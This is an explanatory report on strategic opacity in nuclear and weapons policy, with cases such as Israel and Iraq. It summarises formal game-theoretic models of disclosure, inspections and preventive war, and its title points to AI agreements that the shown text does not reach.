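# Strategic opacity: why states keep rivals unsure of what they possess, and what this means for verifying AI agreements

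## What strategic opacity is and what it hides

Israel has nuclear weapons, but its governments neither confirm nor deny this, a policy known in Hebrew as *amimut*. Since the mid-1960s they have declared that Israel "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". The historian Cohen notes in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, an essay on how Israel governs its arsenal, that Israel began using this formula before it had the weapons. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the usual example of the opposite case, a state suspected of having weapons it lacks. It had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none by the end of the decade, yet foreign governments continued to suspect that it had them until the American-led invasion of 2003. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008) write in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that Saddam appears to have deliberately left those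 governments in doubt, but historians who have read the Iraqi records dispute this.

Strategic opacity is a state's deliberate policy of keeping others unsure what capabilities it has. Israel's conduct clearly fits this definition. Iraq's fits only if Saddam meant to create the doubt, since a government may also fail to dispel a suspicion it doesn't want. Such a policy can achieve deterrence by doubt, in which an attacker holds back because it cannot rule out that the target has a dangerous weapon. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but a state racing for a lead in artificial intelligence must also choose whether to announce its progress, hide it or leave rivals to guess.

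### Secrets, bluffs, intentions and latent weapons

Only a minority of military secrets count as strategic opacity. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law article on government secrets, distinguishes deep secrets from shallow ones, following the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. If an agency holds photographs of detainee abuse, the secret is deep when outsiders have no idea that the photographs exist, and shallow when they know the agency is withholding them but have not seen them. Pozen sees a continuum between the two. Opacity has to be toward the shallow end, because a rival cannot fear a weapon it has never considered. But people who know of a secret can go looking for it, so an opaque state should expect spies, satellites and demands for inspection.

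Strategic opacity differs from bluffing because an opaque state need not make any false claims. A bluff fails once it is exposed, but a government that has neither confirmed nor denied anything has left no statement for an inspector to contradict. Claims that are easy to make also carry little weight to begin with. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon showed that if a state could reduce a rival's demands merely by announcing that it would fight, it would make the announcement whether or not it was true, and the rival would learn nothing. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) warns that governments may be putting themselves in serious danger if they dismiss nuclear threats as bluffs without studying them carefully.

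Ambiguity of intent is doubt about what a state would do with capabilities that everyone knows it has. The standard example is American policy on Taiwan. China can see the American fleet but does not know whether Washington would send it. An inspector could establish whether a weapon exists, but not what Washington would do. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a formal study of this policy, explains that at its best the policy deters China as if the Americans would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan keeps investing in its own defence as if they would not. An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar "calculated ambiguity" in American nuclear doctrine, which leaves open first use in extreme circumstances without telling an opponent what type or size of attack to expect. Writers on Taiwan use "strategic ambiguity" for doubt about intentions, but Baliga and Sjöström use the same phrase for what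 this report calls opacity.

Latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly, differs from opacity because rivals may be quite sure that a latent state has no bomb but has the reactors and engineers to make one. The two overlap when a government encourages doubt about how close it is to having a bomb. An essay in American Affairs suggests that Japan or South Korea might prefer Israel's posture to an open arsenal, because an attempt to acquire nuclear weapons could trigger a pre-emptive strike or strain relations with the United States. Rivals who had known that either country had no bomb would then no longer be sure.

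### Strong and weak states, looking stronger or weaker

A state can be strong or weak, and it can want rivals to think it is stronger or weaker than they otherwise would. The benefits and dangers of keeping rivals unsure of its strength depend on the combination of its strength and its aim.

The easiest case to understand is a weak state that wants to look strong. *Truth or Dare* (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023), a paper on nuclear transparency, points out that a weaker country gains nothing by revealing its weaknesses. If rivals suspect that it has a weapon, it gets some of the protection of having one without the expense of building it. But the suspicion that deters one enemy may also lead other states to impose sanctions, prompt neighbours to arm against a weapon that does not exist, or provoke a preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

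A strong state may want to look weaker to escape the penalties for being openly armed. Baliga and Sjöström quote a North Korean vice minister who told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against the North if they reported back that it already had nuclear weapons. Israel may stay silent about its nuclear weapons for a similar reason, to deter rivals without a declaration that could invite sanctions or encourage a regional arms race. Such a government has the difficult task of keeping rivals unsure enough to spare it the penalties but suspicious enough to stay away.

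A strong state may also feign weakness to lull a rival, which takes more thorough concealment. In the autumn of 1950 China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea over mountain roads, hiding men and equipment by day, while the American command put the number of Chinese "volunteers" at no more than about 70,000. On 24 November General MacArthur launched an offensive, and a mass Chinese counter-attack shattered it. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, argues that China hid its army, even though revealing it might have persuaded the Americans not to unify Korea, because a visible army would have been open to American air attack and might have drawn a larger American effort. China therefore gave up some chance of deterrence for better odds in the war. This is a borderline case of opacity because MacArthur was wrong about China's strength but had little doubt about it.

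Strong states that want to look strong can usually just show what they have, but they also have reasons to show only part of it. An enemy that has seen a weapon can start working on a counter, and *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, describes the resulting trade-off between political advantage in peacetime and effectiveness in war. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could be replicated and if the adversary might not manage to counter it. A partial display can also make a state look stronger than it is. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing a capability so that competitors spend resources defending against something they only half understand. A state can also hide only the size of its arsenal. Britain openly has nuclear weapons, but Oliker and colleagues record that it decided in 2021 to stop publishing the size of its stockpile. Opacity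 risks an arms race, because a rival that has to guess may guess high and build accordingly.

A weak state may have reasons to look weak. A government partway through a secret weapons programme needs its rivals to stay calm until the weapon is ready, and one that has disarmed may want everyone to know it so that sanctions end. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes an Iraq in something like the second position. In her account, further revelations about its weapons from 1991 to 2003 made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also prevented it. A disarmed state stays under sanctions if it fails to convince others that it has disarmed, but convincing them may attract an attacker who had been holding back. The debate over Saddam is therefore partly about whether he was trying to raise or lower foreign estimates of Iraq's weapons.

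### Private information and the puzzle of silence

Fearon's account of war starts from private information, which one side knows about itself and the other can only guess. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting (half of $100, less $20), and any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. With these costs, no bargain is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

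Fearon argues that fully rational governments with identical information should not disagree in this way, so the disagreement must come from private information. Both would gain by sharing it, since war destroys $40 that they could have divided. But according to Fearon, they don't share it because they also want a good bargain. States exaggerate their strength to win concessions, and they conceal it when revealing it would leave them vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

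A state that cannot persuade by talking might persuade by letting inspectors in. This works only for hard information, meaning facts that an inspector could confirm, such as whether a weapon exists. Intentions are soft information, which inspections cannot confirm. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors can establish whether a small state is armed but not whether its leader might pass the weapons to terrorists.

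When states can prove how strong they are, one argument holds that silence should hide nothing. Suppose three states have low, medium and high strength, with values of 1, 2 and 3. A rival thinks each value equally likely, each state wants the rival's estimate to be as high as possible, and any of them can open its arsenal at no cost. If all three stay silent, the rival estimates the average, 2. The high state can raise its estimate to 3 by opening up. Once it does, a silent state must be low or medium, so the estimate for silence drops to 1.5. The medium state then gains by opening up too, which raises its estimate to 2. Only the low state stays silent, so the rival can infer its strength. Economists call this unraveling, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) describes it as a canonical prediction for games of disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set it out in 1981, in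 models of sellers who know the quality of their goods.

Real states do stay silent, so some part of the argument must fail for them. One possible reason is that opening up has a cost, such as showing an enemy where to aim. Suppose the cost is 0.75 in the example. The high state still opens, for a net 2.25. The medium state would net 1.25 by opening, so it stays silent if the rival values silence at 1.5. But if the rival assumes that every silent state is low and values silence at 1, the medium state opens, which makes the rival's assumption correct. Both outcomes are self-consistent. This illustrates a general result of Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, that a positive cost of disclosure does not by itself guarantee that anyone stays silent. They argue for selecting the outcome in which the rival places the highest value on silence that is still rational, which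 here is 1.5.

Weak states can also benefit from silence when other states have nothing they can show. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme in the literature is that unraveling breaks down when outsiders do not know how much evidence someone has and that person cannot prove a lack of it. Suppose half the states at each level of strength cannot prove anything, perhaps because their records are gone. The high and medium states that can prove their strength do so, but the silent group still includes those that cannot, so its average strength is 1.75. A low state that could have revealed itself stays silent and is credited with 1.75 when its true strength is 1.

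The third way silence can persist is the closest to the situation states face. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) shows that full disclosure depends on a sceptical listener being able to attribute silence to a "worst case type", which no other type that could have stayed silent would want to imitate. In the original example, this is the low state. But suppose there are only two possible states, and the low state wants to pass for high to deter attack, while the high state wants to pass for low to escape a preventive strike. The high state then has reason to stay silent if the rival treats a silent state as low, and the low state has reason to do so if the rival treats it as high, so neither interpretation makes both disclose. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the armed state is reluctant to disclose because of soft information, which can't be proved.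 By proving that it has weapons, it may convince the rival that its leader is dangerous, and it has no way to prove otherwise.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives can show what leaders said and ordered, but they are less reliable on leaders' motives, because a ruler may also perform for his own officials. An order also does not establish that anyone obeyed it. Drawing on Iraqi primary sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds that people inside the state argued about what to disclose, and that leaders had more trouble getting subordinates to cooperate with United Nations inspectors than outsiders recognised at the time. Both findings make it harder to explain Iraq's behaviour as one man's plan.

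Comparing states indicates how far a case generalises, but the sample is poor. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen's report on secret weapons for the Washington think tank CSIS, combines historical cases with formal models. Jensen observes that most states conceal or exaggerate their military power, so the historical record is uneven and often biased. The most successful concealments may be missing from it entirely.

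Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple disclosure game to test how people react to silence. If unraveling were complete, only senders with the worst possible news would have any reason to stay silent. Instead, senders revealed good information but withheld bad, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. This is a reason to doubt that unraveling is complete among ordinary people, though governments with intelligence services may be harder to fool.

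Formal models show which behaviour is consistent with a given set of motives and beliefs. Baliga and Sjöström assume inspectors who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, which removes the practical excuses for refusing them. Doubt about what a state has can still persist in their model, but this cannot show that any particular government reasoned as the model's states do.

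## Formal models of doubt as a substitute for weapons

Suppose attacking a neighbour brings a gain of 1 if the neighbour is unarmed and a loss of 2 if it is armed. An attacker that puts the chance of weapons above one in three does better not to attack, so doubt protects unarmed neighbours too. The economist Joel Sobel modelled this kind of protection in *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (1992), taking each country's strength as fixed. Baliga and Sjöström summarise his results as showing that weak countries benefit from doubt because it protects them from attack, while strong countries dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak.

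Models that treat a state's strength as fixed don't explain why it might have weapons. If doubt protects a state that has no weapon, the state has less reason to pay for one. But if rivals realise that such states never pay for weapons, no doubt remains. Baliga and Sjöström therefore let the small power choose whether to arm. In their model, it can arm often enough to worry an attacker, but less often than it would if everyone could see its arsenal.

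### The game

The players are the leader of a big power, which has advanced weapons, and the leader of a small power, which starts without them. The big power's leader privately knows how much he would gain from attacking, and the small power's leader privately knows whether he is "normal" or "crazy". Play then runs as follows:

1. The big power sends a message, which costs nothing and commits it to nothing.
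2. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. If it does, the programme may fail, and only the small power learns the result.
3. The small power admits or refuses inspectors, who would announce without error whether it is armed.
4. The big power attacks or does not.

The payoffs, with the big power's first in each cell, are:

| | Small power armed | Small power unarmed |
|---|---|---|
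| Big power attacks | a − c, γ − α | a, −α |
| Big power does not attack | −d, δ | 0, 0 |

Here a is the big power's gain from attacking, and c is the amount by which the small power's weapons reduce that gain. The small power loses α if it is attacked unarmed, and α − γ if it is attacked with weapons. If the big power leaves an armed state alone, it suffers a harm d, because the weapons may spread. The harm is much larger if the small power's leader is "crazy", which in this model means that he might share the weapons with terrorists. A crazy leader is still rational, but he gets a benefit δ from having weapons in peacetime, which is zero for a normal leader.

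The numbers from here on illustrate the paper's formulas and do not describe any real pair of states. Let a be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and let c be 1.04. The harm d is 0.2 from a normal leader and 5 from a crazy one, and 5% of leaders are crazy, so the average harm is 0.44. A programme succeeds half the time, α is 1.05 and γ is 1.

Baliga and Sjöström sort big powers into doves, opportunists and hawks. A dove has a negative a and would not attack even an unarmed state. A hawk attacks even a state it knows is armed. This is worthwhile if a − 1.04 is greater than −0.44, so a hawk's a is above 0.6. An opportunist has an a between 0 and 0.6 and attacks only if the target is unarmed. With these numbers, half of big powers are doves, 30% are opportunists and 20% are hawks.

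### Disclosure, ambiguity and the silence of an armed state

In the full disclosure equilibrium, the small power always tries to arm and admits inspectors only if it succeeds. A refusal therefore reveals that it is unarmed, much as silence does in the unraveling argument. Weapons deter opportunists, so an armed small power is attacked only by hawks, a 20% chance, while an unarmed one is attacked by everyone except doves, a 50% chance. Having weapons raises a normal leader's expected payoff from −0.525 to −0.01. A programme succeeds half the time, so it is worth about 0.26 to him.

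Suppose that the programme costs 0.23. Baliga and Sjöström divide this cost by the programme's chance of success and by γ, which gives a normalised cost of 0.46. Their analysis assumes that the normalised cost is below a threshold, which is 0.475 in this example. Above the threshold, a normal small power would not arm even if it could not hide its weapons, and the big power would gain nothing from tolerating doubt.

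In the full ambiguity equilibrium the small power never admits inspectors. A weapon that nobody can see does not change the chance of attack. It only reduces the damage, so the programme is worth less than it was under disclosure. A normal leader now arms some of the time. If he always armed, the big power would attack too rarely for the programme to be worth its cost, and if he never did, it would attack so often that he would want to. He is indifferent only when the chance of attack equals the normalised cost, 46%. (The leader need not toss a coin. If rivals do not know exactly what weapons would cost him, he can arm whenever the cost is low enough, and to them his choice still looks like chance.)

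In this equilibrium, an unarmed state has a reason to refuse inspectors, since revealing its weakness would raise its chance of being attacked from 46% to 50%. An armed state could deter opportunists by showing its weapons, but it stays silent because the big power might then think that its leader is crazy. The big power would have some grounds for this suspicion, because a crazy leader values peace with weapons more than a normal one does and so would be more willing to risk showing them. The proof assumes that the big power would become certain that the leader is crazy, but a much smaller shift in belief is enough in this example. About 10% of armed leaders are crazy in this equilibrium, and if revealing weapons raised the big power's estimate to 16%, the chance of attack would be no lower than under silence.

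Unraveling fails in this way only if a crazy leader's weapons are very dangerous, with d larger than c. Otherwise showing weapons would always reduce the chance of attack, and the only equilibrium would be full disclosure.

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, present a simpler version in which the big power is either greedy or fearful. A greedy power wants to seize something and attacks if the small power is unlikely to have weapons, while a fearful one attacks if the small power is likely to have them. If the small power knew its rival was greedy, it would show any weapons it had, and if it knew its rival was fearful, it would prove it had none if that were true. In either case, the rival could infer from silence whether the small power was armed. Doubt can persist only if the small power is unsure which kind of rival it faces, or faces opponents of both kinds.

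Suppose a greedy big power attacks when the chance that the small power has weapons is below 30%, and a fearful one attacks when it is above 60%. In this version, the big power can see how much the small power invests, but not whether the investment worked. A small power that invests just enough for a 30% chance of success, and doesn't reveal the result, is never attacked. If the big power could see the result, the greedy type would attack after a failure and the fearful type after a success. But if the fearful type attacked above 30% and the greedy type attacked below 60%, any investment that deterred the greedy type would provoke the fearful one.

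### Who gains when nobody can look

In the 2008 model, at a normalised cost of 0.46, moving from full disclosure to full ambiguity lowers the chance that the small power is armed from 50% to about 24%, but raises the chance of attack from 35% to 46%. Every type of big power is still better off under ambiguity, and so is a normal small power.

Ambiguity increases attacks because hidden weapons deter fewer opportunists than visible ones. Opportunists whose *a* is between 0.08 and 0.6 make up 26% of big powers. Under disclosure they attack only when the target is unarmed, which is half the time, but under ambiguity they always attack, which adds 13 percentage points to the attack rate. Ambiguity deters only the opportunists whose *a* is below 0.08. They make up 4% of big powers and would attack half the time under disclosure, so deterring them lowers the rate by only 2 points.

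The big power gains because it is less likely to face weapons. A hawk always attacks, and its expected loss from meeting an armed defender falls from 0.52 to 0.25. A dove never attacks, and the harm it expects falls from 0.22 to 0.17. The opportunist whose value of a is exactly 0.08 benefits least. It loses the option of attacking only if the defender is unarmed, which was worth 0.04 to it, but the harm it expects falls by slightly more.

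The small power gains because the extra attacks come when they hurt it least. A normal leader is indifferent between arming and not arming under ambiguity, so his payoff is the same as if he always tried to arm. When the programme fails, the chance of attack is 46% instead of 50%, and each attack avoided raises his payoff by 1.05. When it succeeds, the chance is 46% instead of 20%, but an attack on an armed state lowers his payoff by only 0.05. On balance he gains about 0.015. A crazy leader has more to lose from an attack once he is armed, and gains only if his peacetime benefit from weapons is below about 0.11.

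Ambiguity brings small gains to the two leaders, but the chance that the big power attacks an unarmed state rises from 25% to 35%. Here, ambiguity leads to more wars than disclosure but does more to limit the spread of weapons.

The example also depends on a narrow range of costs. All types of big power prefer ambiguity only if the normalised cost is between about 0.45 and 0.475. This range widens if programmes are more reliable. With a 90% chance of success, it would start at about 0.31, because nearly every small power would be armed under disclosure and an opportunist would learn little from inspections.

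### Cheaper weapons and demands for inspection

If the normalised cost falls to 0.36, weapons are cheap enough that ambiguity hardly discourages arming. The chance that the small power is armed is about 48%, against 50% under disclosure. Doves and hawks still slightly prefer ambiguity, because they would not act on what inspectors told them. But about nine in ten opportunists, those with *a* between about 0.01 and 0.55, now prefer disclosure. They would give up the small reduction in arming to know when it is safe to attack. Below 0.35, ambiguity doesn't reduce arming at all.

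This disagreement makes the opening message useful. In Baliga and Sjöström's "mixed inspections equilibrium", opportunists in the middle of the range send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, and all other big powers send a conciliatory one. After a demand, the small power always tries to arm and admits inspectors if it succeeds. After a conciliatory message, it arms less often and never admits them. In the example, it has a 50% chance of being armed after a demand and about a 41% chance after a conciliatory message.

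| Normalised cost | Equilibrium | Chance small power is armed | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | Full disclosure | 50% | 35% |
| 0.46 | Full ambiguity | 24% | 46% |
| 0.36 | Full disclosure | 50% | 35% |
| 0.36 | Full ambiguity | 48% | 36% |
| 0.36 | Mixed inspections | 43% | 39% |

A demand for inspections can therefore encourage the arming it is meant to detect. The small power expects to be attacked if it refuses inspections or if inspectors find nothing, so it wants to have weapons to show them. The big power would like to promise not to attack a state that proves it is unarmed, but an opportunistic big power could not be trusted to keep that promise. Forgoing inspections partly makes up for the lack of a credible promise, because an opportunist that cannot tell whether the small power is armed may hold back.

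The mixed equilibrium exists only if two conditions hold. First, weapons must be cheap enough for some opportunists to want inspections, so the equilibrium does not exist at a cost of 0.46. Second, the hawks' share of hawks and doves together must be below the normalised cost. Hawks also send the conciliatory message, hoping to find the small power unarmed, so if they are common the message reassures nobody. In the example the hawks' share is 0.29, so the equilibrium exists for costs between 0.29 and about 0.45.

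The order of moves also matters. The small power hears the demand before it decides whether to arm, so it has time to respond. The result therefore applies better to a treaty under negotiation than to a surprise inspection of a programme that has already succeeded or failed.

### When the big power fears only weapons

These benefits of doubt depend on opportunists, who would attack a state because it was unarmed. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, study a big power that has no such motive. It would only lose by attacking an unarmed state, so a small power that can prove it has no weapons is safe. Benson and Wen start from the fact that 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections since 1970, which is hard to explain if doubt is so useful.

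Benson and Wen solve one game in which the big power can see whether the small power has armed and another in which it cannot. Neither game includes the choice between these arrangements as a move, so they compare the payoffs to infer which one a state would choose in advance. The small power is either "motivated", meaning that it benefits from possessing nuclear weapons, or "normal", meaning that weapons are useful to it only in a war. The big power worries only about motivated states, and it can offer to pay for verified disarmament instead of attacking.

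Even here doubt can restrain the big power. Suppose a quarter of small powers are motivated, and the big power would lose 0.5 if a motivated state had weapons. It would lose 0.4 by attacking an armed state and 0.1 by attacking an unarmed one. If it sees a state arm, and believes that only motivated states do so, it attacks, because a loss of 0.4 is better than a loss of 0.5. If it cannot see who has armed, an attack prevents an average loss of 0.125 but causes an average loss of 0.175, so it holds back.

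But this is not enough to make inspections worse for everyone. A normal state is safe under inspections if it stays unarmed, so it has a reason to arm only if being attacked while armed would leave it better off. Benson and Wen find that deterrence by doubt benefits all sides only if the weapon's value in war exceeds the combined cost of building it and fighting, and if possessing it in peacetime is worth still more to a motivated state. Baliga and Sjöström assume instead that weapons never fully make up for being attacked. Under that assumption, neither type arms under inspections over the same range in Benson and Wen's model.

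Benson and Wen divide the possible values of worry and motivation into six regions, and doubt reduces the risk of war in only one of them. They suggest that India may have been in that region before its 1998 nuclear tests, since it valued nuclear weapons both for war and for status, and the United States was not worried enough to try to coerce it. Inspections can help most where worry and motivation are both high. If the advantage weapons give in a war would not by itself justify acquiring them, then with inspections a visible threat of attack keeps both types from arming, whereas without inspections both types arm and the big power attacks.

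In an earlier paper, *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, Benson and Wen (2010) showed that a small power can also use doubt to extract payments from a big power. The small power would not bother to arm if the big power were certain to pay, but the big power would not pay if the small power were certain not to arm. Payments therefore occur only when the big power is unsure whether the small power has armed. The 2012 comparison weakens this argument for doubt, because inspections guarantee payment wherever doubt would make it only possible, by letting the big power see that it is buying out a real weapon.

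The drawback is that both types then arm so that they will be paid to stop, although neither keeps the weapon. Benson and Wen compare these payments to the technical aid that treaty members receive from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2010 that aid came to $114 million for 890 projects. The comparison is loose, because most recipients never built a weapon to trade away.

The main result also reverses in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), where the big power fears weapons. The big power wants to destroy a bomb if there is one and to leave an unarmed rival alone. It relies on an intelligence service that is right more than half the time but not always. Less reliable intelligence creates more doubt, which never makes the small power less likely to build a bomb and, over a considerable range, makes it more likely to build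 one. Whether doubt can replace weapons therefore depends mainly on whether the small power's enemies are tempted by its weakness or alarmed by its strength.

### Inspectors, time, prestige and onlookers

The 2008 model assumes that inspectors are perfect. This matters little for a state that wants to show its weapons, because it can lead inspectors to them. It matters more for a state that wants to prove it has none. Real inspectors may miss something, so even full cooperation can leave some doubt. Benson and Wen add that a state can join an inspection regime and still keep others guessing. They interpret Iraq's behavior this way, though historians dispute that Saddam meant to create the doubt.

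A state that refuses inspectors also faces spies, which the 2008 model leaves out. In the model by Jelnov and colleagues, some leaders would lose so much standing by opening their facilities that they would rather be attacked. A weak state that has built nothing may therefore refuse inspections and be attacked, even though the strong state's intelligence correctly reports no bomb. More accurate intelligence makes the strong state more cautious. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) find that when a weak state gets better at jamming its rival's intelligence, and both sides know how good the jamming is, the weak state's payoff falls and it becomes more likely to admit inspectors.

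The 2008 game is also played only once. Baliga and Sjöström note that real programmes have several stages, and that a state partway through may be open to a pre-emptive attack even if nobody would dare to attack once it had finished. Models of preventive war address this problem. Repetition could also weaken the case for doubt. A big power that dealt with many small ones might earn a reputation for leaving disarmed states alone, which would make inspections less frightening. Weapons also last, so the chance that a small power is armed could grow over time. If it had a fresh 24% chance of becoming armed in each of three periods, it would have a 56% chance of being armed by the end, and a big power that had tolerated the doubt at first might no longer do so.

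Prestige threatens the result more immediately. A weapon brings prestige only if people know about it, and Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that an armed state would reveal itself if such benefits were too large. In the worked example they would have to be very small. Revealing weapons lowers a normal leader's payoff by only about 0.03, because an attack does him little harm once he is armed. If prestige added more than that to his payoff, and survived the attack, he would stop hiding his weapons. Benson and Wen include states that want weapons for status, but in their model the benefit does not depend on whether anyone knows about the weapons. They suggest that North Korea wants nuclear weapons for status and would therefore find doubt useful, but a government that wants recognition as a nuclear power has a reason to test its weapons openly, as North Korea did.

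Finally, the 2008 model leaves out third parties, so neither leader's payoff accounts for a neighbour that arms in response to the doubt or suffers from the additional wars. Baliga and Sjöström leave several big powers to later work, but they expect a dovish one to want less arming and an opportunistic one to want inspections. The small power could then be unsure whether reassuring one of them would invite attack from the other.

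A weak state may even welcome an attack because of how onlookers would react. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) models a weak state that may be a "provocateur", which would gain sympathy at home and abroad if a stronger enemy attacked it and found no bomb. A provocateur never opens its facilities, though in some circumstances it builds a bomb. If the strong state thinks it is probably facing an ordinary weak state, which wants to avoid attack, a provocateur builds nothing and hopes to be attacked. An ordinary weak state in this situation may either build a bomb or open its facilities to prove that it has not, so the strong state treats a refusal to open them as a sign of a bomb. The strong state may therefore attack a provocateur even when a highly accurate intelligence service has correctly reported that there is no bomb.

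## Formal models of hidden arming and preventive war

Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how scholars went from seeing war as a pursuit of victory to seeing it as a failure of bargaining. Fearon argues that private information can cause this failure even when both sides agree on who would probably win.

### Demands that risk war

Suppose state A demands a share of $100, and state B either accepts or fights. In a war, each has an even chance of winning the whole $100, and fighting would cost A $20. A doesn't know what war would cost B, but thinks there is a 60% chance it is $40 and a 40% chance it is $10. B therefore expects $10 from war if its costs are high and $40 if they are low. If A leaves B $40, B always accepts and A keeps $60. If A leaves B only $10, B accepts when its costs are high, and A keeps $90. When B's costs are low, B fights, and A expects $30. The larger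 demand gives A $66 on average, so A makes it and runs a 40% risk of war.

B could prevent the war by convincing A that its costs are low, but A would have no reason to believe a mere claim, since B would say the same if its costs were high. Fearon lists several costly signals a government can send instead, such as building weapons, mobilising troops or signing alliances. These signals don't remove the risk of war and may increase it. Mobilising troops is convincing largely because it could lead to war, a risk a less determined government would not take.

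Fearon thought the same incentives could explain disagreements about military strength, though he noted the theory had not been worked out. In his example, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia and had built an offensive strategy on it. Russia refused to compromise because its leaders did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan might have changed their minds by explaining how it planned to win, but Russia could then have prepared for the attack.

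In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) observes that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. He argues that states conceal their strength because an uninformed enemy fights worse.

### Why arsenals become hard to predict

Fearon takes private information as given. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, argue that states create it themselves when they decide how much to arm before they bargain. States keep this decision secret because a rival that can predict a state's arsenal will offer that state no more than it could win in a war.

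In a simple example, only state A can arm, by building a weapon at a cost of 15. State B cannot see whether A has built it. B offers A a share of 100, and A either accepts or fights. War costs each side 20, and the winner takes all 100. A wins 40% of the time without the weapon and 70% with it, so it expects 20 from war if unarmed and 50 if armed.

If B expected A always to arm, it would offer 50 to avoid a war. A could then skip the weapon, save 15 and still collect 50. If B expected A never to arm, it would offer 20, and A could arm in secret, fight and net 35 instead. A therefore has to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium it arms about 43% of the time. B offers 50 half the time and 20 the other half. An armed A rejects the low offer, so war breaks out about 21% of the time.

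If B could see the weapon, A would always build it and there would be no war. A would net 35 and B would keep 50, the same as their average payoffs under secrecy. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, secrecy reduces arming but increases the risk of war, though in this example neither side gains from secrecy on average.

### Attacking on suspicion

In Meirowitz and Sartori's model, states arm before they bargain, and the rival cannot stop them. Models of preventive war let the rival attack first. Fearon argued that a coming shift in power can lead to such a war because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The shift alone does not explain the war, since a rising state whose promises were credible could offer concessions to avoid being attacked. Models based on this idea treated the shift as something that simply happens, for example because one economy grows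 faster. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Debs and Monteiro make the shift a state's decision. A state may invest in weapons that will be ready only after a delay, during which its rival can attack.

Suppose that weapons would eventually let a target extract 30 from a stronger state. The programme costs the target 15. A preventive attack would stop the programme, but the stronger state would lose 10 and the target 20. If the stronger state thinks the target is arming with probability *q*, it expects to lose 30*q* by waiting, so it should attack if *q* is above one in three. More generally, it should attack if it would lose less from a preventive war than from the expected power shift, which is the size of the shift multiplied by the probability that the target is arming.

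If the stronger state could see every programme, it would attack as soon as one began, because it would lose 10 by attacking and 30 by letting the target arm. The target would know this and would not arm. If the stronger state would lose more than 30 by attacking, it would tolerate even a visible programme, so there would again be no war. Debs and Monteiro find that peace always prevails under perfect information, however large the potential shift in power.

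Now suppose that the stronger state detects only 20% of programmes. If it attacked only when it detected one, arming would give the target an 80% chance of gaining 30 and a 20% chance of losing 20. The average gain of 20 exceeds the programme's cost of 15, so the target would be tempted to arm. But if the target always armed, the stronger state would always attack, and the target would do better to stay unarmed. In equilibrium, the target arms about 38% of the time, and the stronger state attacks 25% of the time when it has detected nothing. Half of the resulting wars are what Debs and Monteiro call "mistaken", because the target was not arming.

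| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance target arms | Chance of attack if nothing is detected | Chance of war | Chance of mistaken war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 36% | 40% | 42% | 26% |
| 20% | 38% | 25% | 31% | 15% |
| Above 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Imperfect detection can keep the peace. If the chance of detecting arming is above 30%, the risk of getting caught deters the target, and the stronger state has no reason to attack without evidence. Below 30%, better detection makes war less likely but arming slightly more likely, because a report that finds nothing reassures the stronger state more.

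Uncertainty leaves both sides worse off. When a programme has a 20% chance of being detected, the stronger state loses 10 on average, as much as if it always attacked, and the target loses 5. Neither would lose anything if programmes were visible.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that war becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the feared shift grows relative to the losses from attacking. If the shift in the example rises from 30 to 40, the chance of war at 20% detection rises from 31% to 50%, and about two-thirds of the wars are mistaken. In this simple version, halving the stronger state's losses from attacking to 5 instead leaves the chance of war near 30%, but the target arms less often, so about 70% of wars are mistaken.

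### Watching a programme advance

A government that suspects a weapons programme usually watches it for years. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that gets imperfect information about a rival's progress. Without a nonproliferation deal, the state waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. It can wait while the programme is far from success, but not too long, because in the model no war occurs once the rival has the weapon, as Bas and Coe prove in their appendix.

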